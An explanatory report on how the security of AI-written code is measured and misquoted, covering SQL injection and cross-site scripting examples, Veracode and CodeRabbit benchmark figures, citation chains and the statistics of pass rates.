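# How reliable is the evidence on the security of AI-generated code?

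## How flaws in AI-written code are produced, found and counted

AI coding tools turn instructions in ordinary language into computer programs. Some of those programs contain security flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider read, change or destroy data they should not be able to reach. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on secure code generation, dates the practical concern to 2021, when OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot became publicly available. Academics, security companies and journalists have since published widely differing figures on the problem. Much of the disagreement arises because they count different things. One study counts answers to test tasks, another counts programs on the internet, and a third counts break-ins, but headline writers call all of them "vulnerabilities".

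### One query, written two ways

Most websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands, called queries, in a language named SQL. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, built a test task around one such query. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), the model receives a short Python function with a gap in it and a comment asking for every column of the `users` table where the ID matches the one the user typed. Either of these fills the gap:

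```python
# Joined string (unsafe)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Parameterised query (safe)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

Both versions return the right row when the user types an ordinary ID. The first inserts the typed text directly into the command, so nothing marks where the programmer's command ends and the user's text begins. Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` produces a query ending in `WHERE id = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row and the database returns the whole table. The second version sends the command and the typed text separately, with a question mark in the command as a placeholder for the text. If someone tries the same attack, the database searches for a user whose ID is that entire string and finds no match.

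This error is called SQL injection, and the trick above follows an example in *CWE-89*, an entry in the catalogue of such errors kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. The entry also gives a more destructive example. On database servers that accept several commands at once, typing `name'; DELETE FROM items; --` empties a table called `items`. Filtering the input by hand is a poor substitute for the parameterised form. Stripping out apostrophes makes the attack harder, but it also corrupts names such as O'Reilly.

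A model may write either version because the request does not specify which. Programmers asking for a query usually care whether it fetches the right rows, and both versions do. Models learn from public code that contains both versions, and Veracode thinks it unlikely that anyone labelled the examples as safe or unsafe. Some public projects, such as WebGoat, contain vulnerabilities on purpose. Surrounding code probably matters too. Veracode expects a model to follow the style of any queries already in the file, so it left existing queries out of its task.

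Unfamiliarity with secure coding rules explains only some of the flaws in AI-written code. Patir and colleagues asked four AI systems 6,382 questions about secure coding, and average scores ranged from 86 to 97 percent depending on the system and the rulebook. Yet one of the four, OpenAI's small GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack on only 60.5 percent of a set of short programming tasks. Adding a security reminder to the prompt raised that to 72.3 percent.

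Models now usually avoid SQL injection. They passed 83 percent of the tasks testing for it in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), but 15 percent of those testing for cross-site scripting, an error in which a web page displays a visitor's text without disabling any code in it. Veracode's explanation is that a parameterised query is right in every setting, whereas avoiding cross-site scripting requires knowing which data came from outsiders, which is seldom clear from a single function.

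### From a generated flaw to an exploited one

"AI code is insecure" can mean that a model generates a weakness, that the weakness survives review, that someone deploys the program containing it, that an attacker could exploit it where the program runs, or that an attacker does exploit it.

Programmers save work to a project's history in batches called commits. In many teams the commits then go into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues and automated checks examine before anyone merges it into the main program. A reviewer may spot the joined string at this stage, or may run out of time. Tanya Janca, who teaches secure coding, described an unfinished review in Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026). She had an AI tool translate 80 training examples into another programming language and did not get round to checking them all. At about number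 64, in front of the client, she discovered that the tool had removed her error handling and that the program now printed its internal error details on the screen.

A good deal of merged code never reaches the public, and code that does may still be out of an attacker's reach. Veracode's fragment, for example, takes the ID from the keyboard of whoever runs the program. If that person already has full access to the database, the joined string gives them nothing new. But if the same function were behind a public web form, a stranger could copy the table. According to MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011), a weakness might have no security relevance until it is in deployed software that attackers may be able to reach. Similarly, a flaw in a library borrowed from another project matters far more if the program actually calls the faulty part, which security staff call reachability.

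The last event happens only if an attacker chooses to act, and it is recorded only if the victim notices. When Janca asked an audience of almost all application security staff who was having software security incidents, perhaps a third raised a hand. She told the rest that they were having incidents without knowing it. Her remark was a teacher's provocation, not a measurement, but it suggests how incomplete the records are.

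A rate at one of these stages does not determine the rate at the next. Suppose two teams each take in 1,000 AI-written database functions, and 170 of them contain the joined string, in line with Veracode's 83 percent pass rate. Reviewers on the first team catch 90 percent of these flaws, so 17 get through. The second team merges anything that runs, so all 170 get through. The review figures are invented, but any difference in the share of flaws caught would change how many survive, even when the generation rate is the same.

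Multiplying an average from one study by an average from another does not solve this problem, because reviewers presumably catch the obvious errors first, leaving flaws that are not typical of those originally introduced. A short list of known attacks does not show that flaws are rare either, since there may be many that nobody has tried to exploit. Veracode (2026) announced in October that the average pass rate had risen to 62 percent, with the best models at 73 percent. This was an improvement in code generation, but it did not show how much flawed code was running.

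### What the catalogues count

Most of the vocabulary comes from two catalogues. The first, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of error, such as SQL injection, which is number 89. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, the underlying condition, from a vulnerability, which is an instance of it in a specific product that an attacker can exploit. The second catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. One type of weakness can account for many vulnerabilities. In July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 27,427 vulnerabilities under SQL injection, not all of them with CVE numbers.

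A study that gives a model test tasks finds weaknesses. Counting these as vulnerabilities would inflate the total, because a vulnerability requires a product and a way in for an attacker, and a test task has neither. CVE counts are too low, because a flaw that a company finds in its own website and fixes without announcing it may never enter the catalogue.

Many reports use the OWASP Top 10 as a yardstick. In it, OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, ranks ten categories of risk to web applications. The current edition puts broken access control first, meaning failures to stop users doing things they have no permission to do. Eight of the categories come from test data on more than 2.8 million applications, and practitioners voted in the other two. The ten categories cover 248 of the 968 entries in the CWE dictionary, about a quarter, so code that "contains an OWASP Top 10 vulnerability"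 does not necessarily contain one of the worst errors. The injection category alone includes both cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which OWASP describes respectively as frequent with low impact and rare with high impact.

Methods of counting flaws also differ. If an application contains the joined string in 40 places, an automated scanner reports 40 findings, while a human tester tends to report the problem once. OWASP counts only whether an application has a given weakness, so four instances count the same as 4,000. All three counts are defensible, but readers can't compare them unless each source states its denominator, the total that the number of flaws is divided by, such as lines of code, tasks, commits or applications.

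### How a study decides that code is insecure

Most studies use a static analyser, a tool that looks for weaknesses by reading code without running it. To find SQL injection, the analyser traces whether a user's text can reach a query without first being made safe. A false positive is an alarm over harmless code, such as a query built by joining strings when the added string is a constant that no outsider can change. A false negative is a real flaw that the tool misses, perhaps because the user's text passes through several files before reaching the query. Veracode, which sells such a tool, says that all static analysers can produce both and that the trade-off between them is fundamental.

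The main alternative is an exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it. For the example above, the test would submit the malicious ID and check whether other people's records came back. Patir and colleagues describe a static label as "a property of the checker" and a passed exploit test as a property of the code itself. This slightly overstates what exploit tests show, since a program that withstands one attack may be vulnerable to another that nobody wrote a test for. Some studies rely instead on an expert's judgement or on a second AI model.

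Broken programs complicate all of these methods, because a web application that fails to start cannot leak anything, and a scoring rule that checks only for flaws will count it as secure. Patir and colleagues had an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, attempt 392 web applications. Only 12.8 percent worked, and 3.8 percent both worked and resisted attack. A rule that passed every program without a demonstrated flaw could count the 87.2 percent that did not work as secure along with that 3.8 percent, giving a security rate of 91 percent. The review therefore reports the share of programs that both work and are secure. Veracode's security pass rate is the share of test tasks on which the analyser found no targeted flaw. The code must compile, but the test does not check that it does the job. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found that secure but useless answers were extremely rare, which is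 plausible for one-function tasks but would be much less so for whole applications.

### Bare models and coding agents

Many published figures describe a model working alone, writing code from a prompt without running it. Programmers increasingly work with coding agents, systems that let a model edit files, run commands and test its work before handing it over. Using an agent can greatly change the results. Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini one attempt at each of 119 short tasks and found that it produced secure, working code on 72 of them (60.5 percent) on its own and on 109 (91.6 percent) inside OpenAI's Codex agent software.

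The gain was much smaller on whole web applications, from 34.2 to 41.8 percent. So a bare-model figure may badly overstate the flaws an agent would leave in a small function, but it would be rash to assume that an agent helps as much with a complete application. If a figure is labelled only "AI", readers can't tell which case applies.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence turn up in the debate, and each bears on a different part of the path from generation to attack.

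| Kind of evidence | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks: researchers give models fixed tasks and score the output | How often does this model, prompted this way, write a flaw on these tasks? | How many such flaws reach deployed software? |
| Studies of published code: researchers scan public projects for code that appears to come from AI | Which detectable weaknesses remain in code that people chose to commit? | How secure is private code, or AI code that carries no identifying mark? |
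| Experiments with developers: people do the same task with and without AI | Does access to the tool change the security of what people hand in? | Does the effect last in a team with its own reviewers and months to work? |
| Company data: firms analyse their own or their customers' code | How did findings change in these firms as AI use grew? | Did AI cause the change, and do other firms see it? |
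| Surveys: developers and managers fill in questionnaires | What do they believe, and what do they say they do? | How many flaws does the code contain? |
| Incident records: CVE entries, breach reports, post-mortems | Which flaws did somebody find, or attackers use? | What share of AI-written code is flawed or attacked? |

Only the experiments include a human baseline, which is the flaw rate of people doing the same work without AI, measured in the same way. In studies of published code and incident records, someone must also decide whether AI wrote the code, usually from marks that a tool left in the project's history. This step is called AI attribution.

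No row covers every event from the first to the last. Post-mortems, the reports organisations write after an incident, could close part of the gap by recording who or what wrote the faulty line, but organisations rarely share them. Janca, a lead author on the OWASP Top 10, wanted the 2025 edition to warn about vibe coding, the practice of accepting AI-written programs with little or no reading of the code. She told Stack Overflow that her colleagues replied that there was "literally zero data" in their set to support the warning. They added it outside the ranked ten and said that it lacked data. The lack of data is not evidence that the code is safe, because the contributors had tested applications for weaknesses, and such tests don't identify who or what wrote the code.

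### Questions to put to a figure

Anyone who meets a number about the security of AI-written code can ask, in this order:

1. Who first published it, and does the original give the same number for the same thing?
2. What is it a percentage of, and which of the five events does it describe?
3. How did the researchers choose the tasks, the code or the applications?
4. What detection method decided that the code was insecure, and how often is that method wrong?
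5. How do people do on the same work without AI?
6. Can someone else repeat the result, and does it hold for the models and agents now in use?
7. If it counts CVEs or incidents, who recorded them, and how did anyone establish that AI wrote the code?
8. If it comes from a survey, who answered, and were they in a position to know?
9. Who paid for the work, and what do they sell?
10. What study would settle the question better?
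11. How much of the claim does the evidence support today?

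## Tracing a quoted figure to its source

The first check on any figure is to find the study it came from and compare the wording. The number, what was counted, the denominator, and any qualifier such as "up to" or "in high-risk scenarios" should all match. Writers usually copy the number correctly but often change or omit the other three.

Figures with unusual digits are the easiest to trace, because unrelated studies rarely produce the same one by chance. A reader can trace a figure by searching for it with a word or two from the claim, sorting the results by date, and following the links back to the people who collected the data.

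### The history of "2.74 times"

The claim that AI-written code has 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), a blog post published on 17 December. The company, which sells automated code review, compared 470 pull requests, some AI-assisted and some it took to be human-written, and wrote that security issues were "up to 2.74× higher" in the AI-assisted group. In a press release the same day, it put the rise in security vulnerabilities at "1.5–2x".

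The two figures are compatible, because "up to" marks the largest of several ratios. Neither text names the category with the largest ratio. Pixee, a company that sells automated fixes, gives ratios by category in its newsletter for 19 to 24 December, *AI Code Ships With 2.74× More Security Flaws*. They are 2.74 for cross-site scripting, 1.91 for insecure object references (which can let a user open someone else's record by changing an ID) and 1.88 for improper password handling.

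News coverage from the same month confirms that the overall ratio for security findings was lower than 2.74. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* gave 1.57, and Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gave about 1.5. At 1.57, if a batch of human pull requests produced 100 security findings, the same number of AI-assisted pull requests would produce about 157. Applying 2.74 to all security findings would raise that to 274, roughly tripling the excess over the human batch.

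Help Net Security reported a fourth category, insecure deserialisation (unpacking stored data without checking it), at about 1.8. All four published categories are therefore above the overall ratio of 1.57. An overall ratio can't be lower than every ratio that goes into it, so CodeRabbit must have found other kinds of security issue, left out of the headlines, where the gap was smaller.

Pixee named the right category in its list but not in its headline. In *The 2.74× Problem*, a longer Pixee post of 29 December, Patel (2025) also used "Nearly 3× More Security Flaws" in the title but applied 2.74 to cross-site scripting in the text. Later writers mostly repeated the broader claim from the headlines. In *Vibe-Coded Apps Security Audit*, a blog post of 1 March updated on 31 October, Ganglani (2026) wrote "a 2.74x higher rate of security vulnerabilities" and credited research on Towards Data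 Science, a site that publishes articles about data and programming.

GetSetLive's *The Hidden Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a blog post from about April 2026, credits Veracode instead. According to the post, Veracode tested 576,000 samples and found "2.74 times more security vulnerabilities than human-written code". The post later gives 576,000 as the size of a different study, on how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. It also gives failure rates for human programmers, such as 31 percent for cross-site scripting, although Veracode tested only models. It reports SQL injection in 42 percent of AI-written database queries, but models failed 17 percent of the SQL injection tasks in Veracode's 2026 report.

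IBM's *Vibe coding security risks aren't like ordinary security risks*, which cites data from May 2026, describes a "December 2025 study" that found vulnerabilities in 45 percent of development tasks and 2.74 times more security issues in AI-assisted pull requests. The two figures come from different studies. The 45 percent comes from Veracode's test of models, published in July 2025, and the 2.74 comes from CodeRabbit's study of pull requests.

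### The merged "40 to 45 percent"

On 11 September 2026, The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* stated that New York University (NYU), Stanford and Veracode had "each found" that roughly 40 to 45 percent of the code AI assistants generate contains a known vulnerability. Only two of the three institutions measured anything comparable.

The NYU researchers had GitHub Copilot complete programming scenarios built around MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and about 40 percent of the programs were vulnerable. According to Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), the press release for its first report, models introduced vulnerabilities "in 45 percent of cases" across 80 curated tasks. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) states more fully that when models could choose between a secure and an insecure method,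 they chose the insecure one 45 percent of the time.

The Stanford study compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not. By The AI Downside's own account, the assisted group wrote less secure code on four of five tasks and felt more confident about it. That account contains no figure of 40 to 45 percent. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports the results separately, giving 40 percent for the programs Copilot generated and a comparison for the human participants.

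An accurate version of the claim is that, on tasks chosen to invite security flaws, Copilot wrote vulnerable programs about 40 percent of the time in NYU's 2021 study, and the models Veracode tested in 2025 did so 45 percent of the time.

Even the closeness of those two numbers means little, because each depends on the mix of tasks. Veracode's 2026 pass rates were 83 percent for SQL injection and 15 percent for cross-site scripting. At those rates, the models would fail 51 percent of a test split evenly between the two, but only 34 percent of a test with three SQL injection tasks for every cross-site scripting task.

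### Counting studies, not citations

Patel announced that "five independent studies converge", and the post names five sources. By its own descriptions, they measured the following:

| Source | What it measured | Compares AI code with human code? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues in 470 pull requests | Yes |
| OX Security | Ten recurring bad patterns in AI-written code | No |
| Checkmarx | Answers from 900 security and development professionals; 81 percent of organisations admit knowingly shipping vulnerable code | No |
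| Black Duck | Survey answers on confidence, policies and false alarms | No |
| Veracode, *State of Software Security* | How long organisations take to fix flaws: 252 days on average | No |

Only one of the five datasets supports the claim that AI code has more flaws than human code. Patel concedes that the studies measure "different aspects of the same phenomenon", but a slow repair queue would look the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

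Summaries of other people's research add still more citations. In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published research notes on AI-written code, which it marked as unofficial and AI-assisted. Its note of 4 April repeats a claim that developers with AI assistants introduce security findings at ten times the usual rate. The Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a government site, has almost the same sentence. IBM gives matching figures, with code shipped four times faster and containing ten times as many flaws. It cites the result twice, first as "one analysis" and later under the name of Apiiro, a security company. A reader could count four references here, but all of them appear to rest on Apiiro's data.

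The wording also changed, from ten times as many flaws to "ten times the rate". If "four times faster" means four times as much code in the same period, ten times as many flaws is 2.5 times as many per line of code. "Ten times the rate" would then be correct only for flaws per month, not flaws per line.

The Alliance also gets credit for work it only passed on. GetSetLive wrote that the Alliance tracked 35 CVEs caused by AI-generated code in March 2026, but Georgia Tech did the tracking through its Vibe Security Radar. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-written code, cites the Radar directly.

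Readers can also mistake one study for two when writers credit it to different names. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the 45 percent figure to "Wessling". Jens Wessling is Veracode's chief technology officer, so a literature review that listed Wessling and Veracode separately would count the same finding twice. Ganglani's post may contain a similar duplicate. Besides the 2.74 figure, it credits Black Duck with finding 75 percent more misconfigurations in AI co-authored code. CodeRabbit reported 75 percent more logic and correctness issues, a category that includes misconfigurations, so both of Ganglani's figures may come from the same 470 pull requests.

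### When agreement between studies counts

Ten articles that quote one study provide no more evidence than the study itself. Additional studies add evidence only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Suppose five studies estimate the same failure rate, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the five estimates has a typical error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If all five studies reuse one dataset, the average's typical error stays at 10 points.

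In most real cases, the studies' errors are partly correlated. If the correlation between the errors of any two studies is *r*, then *n* studies of equal quality provide as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, five studies with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent studies.

Studies of different code can still share errors. For example, two teams that scan different projects with the same static analyser will both get its false positives. NYU and Veracode tested different models on different tasks, so their results are partly independent. However, NYU built its scenarios from MITRE's list, and Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* describes Veracode's tasks as "designed to expose common software weaknesses" from MITRE's catalogue. Choosing tasks this way probably raises both figures, so their agreement doesn't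 show how often ordinary AI-written code is flawed.

Two studies must also measure the same quantity for one to confirm the other. SoftwareSeni's *The 2.74x vulnerability multiplier* is more careful than most in explaining that 2.74 applies only to cross-site scripting and that people often confuse it with the 1.7 for issues of all kinds. It then offers Veracode's 45 percent as independent corroboration, but that is a failure rate for AI code alone, and a ratio also needs a human baseline. The ratio would be 2.74 if people failed 16.4 percent of Veracode's tasks, but 1 if they failed 45 percent. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code, notes that benchmark studies typically have no matched human baseline, so few of them could confirm a ratio.

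*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used its own data and found fewer alerts in AI-generated code than in human code, at 10.04 and 13.56 per thousand lines, a ratio of 0.74. High-risk alerts were about equally common in both, and AI code did worse in C. This may not contradict CodeRabbit, which counted issues per pull request, because AI-assisted pull requests tend to be larger. But the study is a separate test of whether AI code has more flaws, and a search limited to repetitions of the 2.74 figure would miss it.

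### Signs of a broken chain

The clearest warning sign is a figure with no link to the study behind it. In *Understanding Security Risks in AI-Generated Code*, Stiefel (2025) wrote that "a recent study" found design flaws or known vulnerabilities in 62 percent of AI-generated solutions. The article lists five papers as further reading but doesn't link the figure to any of them. It is a guest post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website by an employee of Endor Labs, a security company, so anyone who cites the 62 percent as the Alliance's finding is crediting the publisher instead of the researchers.

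A change in what a figure counts is harder to notice. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) refers specifically to "44% of AI code generation tasks". OECD's *AI-Generated Code Found to Contain Security Flaws in Nearly Half of Cases* (2025), a page with an AI-generated summary, changed the tasks to "45% of AI-generated code" on the day of the 2025 release, which implies that Veracode sampled all the code AI writes. Tanium's *Vibe coding may be unstoppable here's how to rein in the risks* reports 45 percent of "more than 100 AI-generated code samples", but Veracode tested more than 100 models, which at 80 tasks each would have produced at least 8,000 answers. The unit can change even within one article. Patel first reports CodeRabbit's finding of 68 percent more defects per pull request, but later reports 68 percent more issues "per unit of code", which CodeRabbit did not measure.

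A figure quoted without conditions usually had some in the original source, and dropping them makes the claim broader even when the number stays the same. *VibeGuard* correctly reports the NYU result as vulnerable code in "about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios". Without "security-sensitive scenarios", the figure would seem to apply to everything Copilot writes, not just to risky tasks.

CodeRabbit's *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report* is free, but readers must fill in a sign-up form with their contact details to get it. The form doesn't affect whether the results are right, but it encourages writers to work from the blog post, the press release or each other's articles, and it stops readers from checking a number quickly. A writer who hasn't seen the full report can still quote the figure honestly by keeping the "up to" in CodeRabbit's "up to 2.74×" and crediting the detail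 about cross-site scripting to Pixee.

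## Working out what a headline percentage measures

Veracode has run its test of AI-written code five times since July 2025. The company announced an average security pass rate of 55 percent in the first edition, 56 percent in July 2026 and 62 percent in October 2026. It has also published enough of the method and results for readers to redo most of the arithmetic, and the recalculated figures don't always match the headlines.

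### The 80 tasks

The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, the use of an insecure cryptographic algorithm, and log injection. An insecure cryptographic algorithm is an outdated way of scrambling data that attackers can break. Log injection occurs when a program copies a user's text into its activity log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

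Every task, like the `users` table query, is a single function with a gap to fill. The prompt doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the result for the weakness the task targets.

Veracode chose these four weaknesses because its analyser detects them accurately, they matter to OWASP, and a programmer can meet each request in at least one secure and one insecure way. A failure rate of 45 percent means that the average model took the insecure option on 36 of the 80 tasks. Much of the code people ask AI to write involves no such choice. A function that sorts a list of dates, for example, contains no database query that could be insecure.

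Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) correctly gives the 45 percent as a share of generation tasks, but its introduction describes it as "nearly half of all AI-generated code".

### Breakdowns that don't average to the headline

Each weakness accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks, and so does each language. If every answer counts, the average of the four weakness rates should equal the overall pass rate, and so should the average of the four language rates. In the July 2026 report, neither does:

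- By weakness: (86.71 + 82.51 + 15.36 + 12.43) / 4 = 49.3
- By language: (62.53 + 58.24 + 56.75 + 30.00) / 4 = 51.9
- Headline: 56.3

The headline percentage is the average for the 11 new models on that edition's leaderboard, which scored 50, 51, 51, 52, 52, 53, 57, 61, 62, 62 and 68. The 99.9 percent printed beside it, for code that compiles, also matches the average for these models, since ten scored 100 percent and one scored 99. Code from 2023 models compiled far less reliably, so including them would lower that average.

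But Veracode's download page attributes the 56 percent to more than 100 models. That cannot be correct, because the report gives averages of 51.34 percent for coding-specialised models and 52.38 percent for general-purpose models, and no mixture of those two groups can average 56 percent.

The gap was wider in October. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, averaged the 18 scores on the new leaderboard and got 62.1, but the weakness rates averaged 50.4 and the language rates 52.9. Vonk suggested that Veracode might have weighted the categories differently or used different numbers of tasks in them, and noted that the October announcement doesn't include this information.

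| Edition | Headline | Average of the four weakness rates | Average of the four language rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Spring 2026 | 55 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| July 2026 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| October 2026 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 52.9 |

A likelier explanation is that the breakdowns pool all the models Veracode has ever tested, while the recent headlines cover only the new ones. Veracode's charts by weakness and language do plot older models alongside new ones. That the printed averages cover the same models is an inference, but it can be checked. Veracode had tested just over 150 models by spring 2026, so with July's 11 the total was about 161. Adding 18 models with an average of 62.1 to 161 with an average of 51.9 gives

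(161 × 51.9 + 18 × 62.1) / 179 = 52.9,

which matches the October figure by language. The same sum by weakness gives 50.6, close to the actual 50.4. It assumes that October's models were all new to the series and that Veracode kept the 80 tasks.

If the pooling explanation is right, the October breakdown hides most of the change. Vonk's table shows the average for cross-site scripting rising from 15 to 18 percent. For 18 new models to move the average of all 179 that far, they must have scored about (179 × 18 − 161 × 15.36) / 18, or 42 percent. The same calculation gives them about 94 percent on both SQL injection and cryptography and 14 percent on log injection. These four estimates average 61 percent, close to the headline figure of 62. So the new models probably improved a lot on cross-site scripting and hardly at all on log injection.

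Pooling can't explain why the first edition's headline figure was at least four percentage points above its breakdowns, because that edition had no earlier models to pool. It also doesn't explain why the weakness rates always average two or three points less than the language rates, when both should cover the same answers. Two of Veracode's published rules might explain these gaps. Veracode doesn't analyse code that fails to compile, and it leaves groups of answers out of the breakdowns unless more than half of them compile. Either rule could upset the balance between categories, especially for older models, but Veracode hasn't said how much difference they make.

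### How the choice of tasks sets the score

Even a correctly calculated average depends on which weaknesses it includes. Removing log injection from the July 2026 average by weakness would raise it from 49.3 to 61.5 percent, a gain twice as large as the improvement Veracode announced in October. Removing cryptography instead would lower it to 36.8 percent. In both cases, the models and their answers would be the same.

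Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a test because they are simple and anyone can undo them, but they aren't an estimate of how often programmers ask for each kind of code. A company could reweight the results to match its own work. If it never uses Java, for example, it could leave that language out, which raises the July average by language from 51.9 to 59.2.

Another test of four models from the July leaderboard shows how much the percentage can change when both the tasks and the pass rule differ. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. An answer passed if it worked and avoided the intended flaw, and only 24 to 36 percent did both. No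 model on Veracode's leaderboard scored below 50 percent. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different tasks and Veracode didn't check whether the code worked.

### What a model can learn from one function

Unlike with database queries, the right way to handle text on a web page or in a log depends partly on where the text came from. Veracode acknowledged in 2025 that models have "no way of determining" which variables need cleaning, because its tasks show only the individual function. Models sometimes clean a variable with a familiar name, such as "username". Veracode deliberately limited the number of names that would give the answer away.

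This affects half the test. A model that always chose the safe query and the safe cryptography, but cleaned variables only when told they held user input, would pass 40 of the 80 tasks and score 50 percent. In July 2026, six of the 11 models scored between 50 and 53 percent. The test's design may therefore partly explain what Veracode called a "ceiling that won't break."

Veracode left out another weakness, path manipulation, in which a user's input leads a program to the wrong file, because a model can't determine which files a particular application should allow. A similar objection applies less strongly to cross-site scripting and log injection, because a model can pass those tasks by cleaning all text by default, wherever it came from, as many web frameworks already do. This occasionally causes a display error, when the program cleans text that an earlier step had already cleaned.

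The low scores are therefore evidence of models' habits when they lack information. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model could trace a user's input through a complete application, because the test never provides one. In July 2026, Veracode called the poor results "an architectural limitation" that more training data wouldn't solve, but its later figures make that hard to accept for cross-site scripting. In its August follow-up test, *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.5 passed 50 percent of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60 percent, although neither could see more than the function.

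Vonk reports from a TechTarget interview that Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, thinks the gains on cross-site scripting don't yet prove that models can identify which inputs come from users. That seems right, because a model that has learned to insert text into pages by the safe method will pass more often without tracing where the text came from. The resulting code is still safer, and the reason may not matter to the person using it.

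### How far chance could move a score

A different set of 80 tasks would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 70 percent on 80 tasks, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 80), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 60 to 80 percent.

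Veracode's 80 tasks come in 16 sets of five, and the tasks in each set share a weakness and a language, so they aren't independent. A model that writes one safe C# query will probably write the other four safely too. If the results within each set have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented but plausible figure), the 80 tasks provide as much information as about 27 independent ones (80 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The standard error is then about 9 percentage points.

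That larger error matters for estimating how a model would do on other weaknesses and languages. For these 16 combinations alone, the error is slightly below 5 points, because Veracode fixed the number of tasks in each and no model could get an easier mix by luck. For example, a model that passed 95 percent of the easier half and 45 percent of the harder half would score 70 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points.

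Testing more models doesn't fix this, because they all answer the same 80 questions. Java's low score comes from 20 functions, only five of which involve SQL injection. If two of those five were unusually difficult, every model's Java score would be lower.

Comparisons between models are more precise than the models' separate standard errors suggest, because all the models get the same tasks. If two models scoring near 70 percent had each been given a separate random set of 80 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. With shared tasks, only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose the first model passes six tasks that the second fails, and the second passes four that the first fails. The first then leads by two tasks, or 2.5 points, with a standard error of about √10 / 80, or 4 points. That lead is still too small to show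 which model is better.

Veracode's August test produced a lead of about that size. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 68, a difference of one or two tasks. Veracode put more emphasis on Python, where Sol scored 85 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 70. But there are only 20 Python tasks, so if Veracode ran each once, the gain was three tasks. If the models' results differed only on those three tasks and the models were equally good, Sol would win all three one time in eight. Veracode also compared four languages and four weaknesses, which made it more likely that a striking result would appear somewhere by chance.

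Veracode warned readers not to assume from the Python gain that real Python applications had become safer. It suggested that the gain might have occurred because many risky choices in Python are short and explicit, so a few better defaults could have a noticeable effect. But most of its examples, such as unsafe ways of loading stored data, aren't among the four weaknesses in the test. It would have been better to repeat the 20 tasks several times before trying to explain the gain.

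Veracode wrote that the 18 points between first and last place on the July leaderboard weren't noise, and it is likely right. The models all answered the same tasks, and more than half of them scored within three points of each other, so chance was probably producing gaps much smaller than 18 points. If 11 equally secure models had instead each answered a separate random set of 80 tasks, the gap between the best and worst would have averaged 17 or 18 points by chance alone. Veracode didn't publish its calculation, and in the spring it had described some new models as "within the margin of error" of an older one without giving the margin.

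### Comparing one edition with the next

In its press release of 29 October 2026, Veracode announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol led with "a Record 73%, Breaking the Previous High of 68%". GPT-5.5 scored the 68 percent in July 2026, but it wasn't the previous high. In 2025, Veracode had published scores of 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 70 percent for GPT-5, using the same 80 tasks as the first edition. In a press release that November, Veracode (2025) called the 72 percent "the highest recorded to date". Veracode mentioned that score again in its July 2026 report, noting that the new leader, GPT-5.5, was four points behind it.

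So 73 percent was a record by one point, not five. That margin is smaller than one task, since each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points. 72 percent of 80 is 57.6 and 73 percent is 58.4, so both scores are closest to 58 tasks passed.

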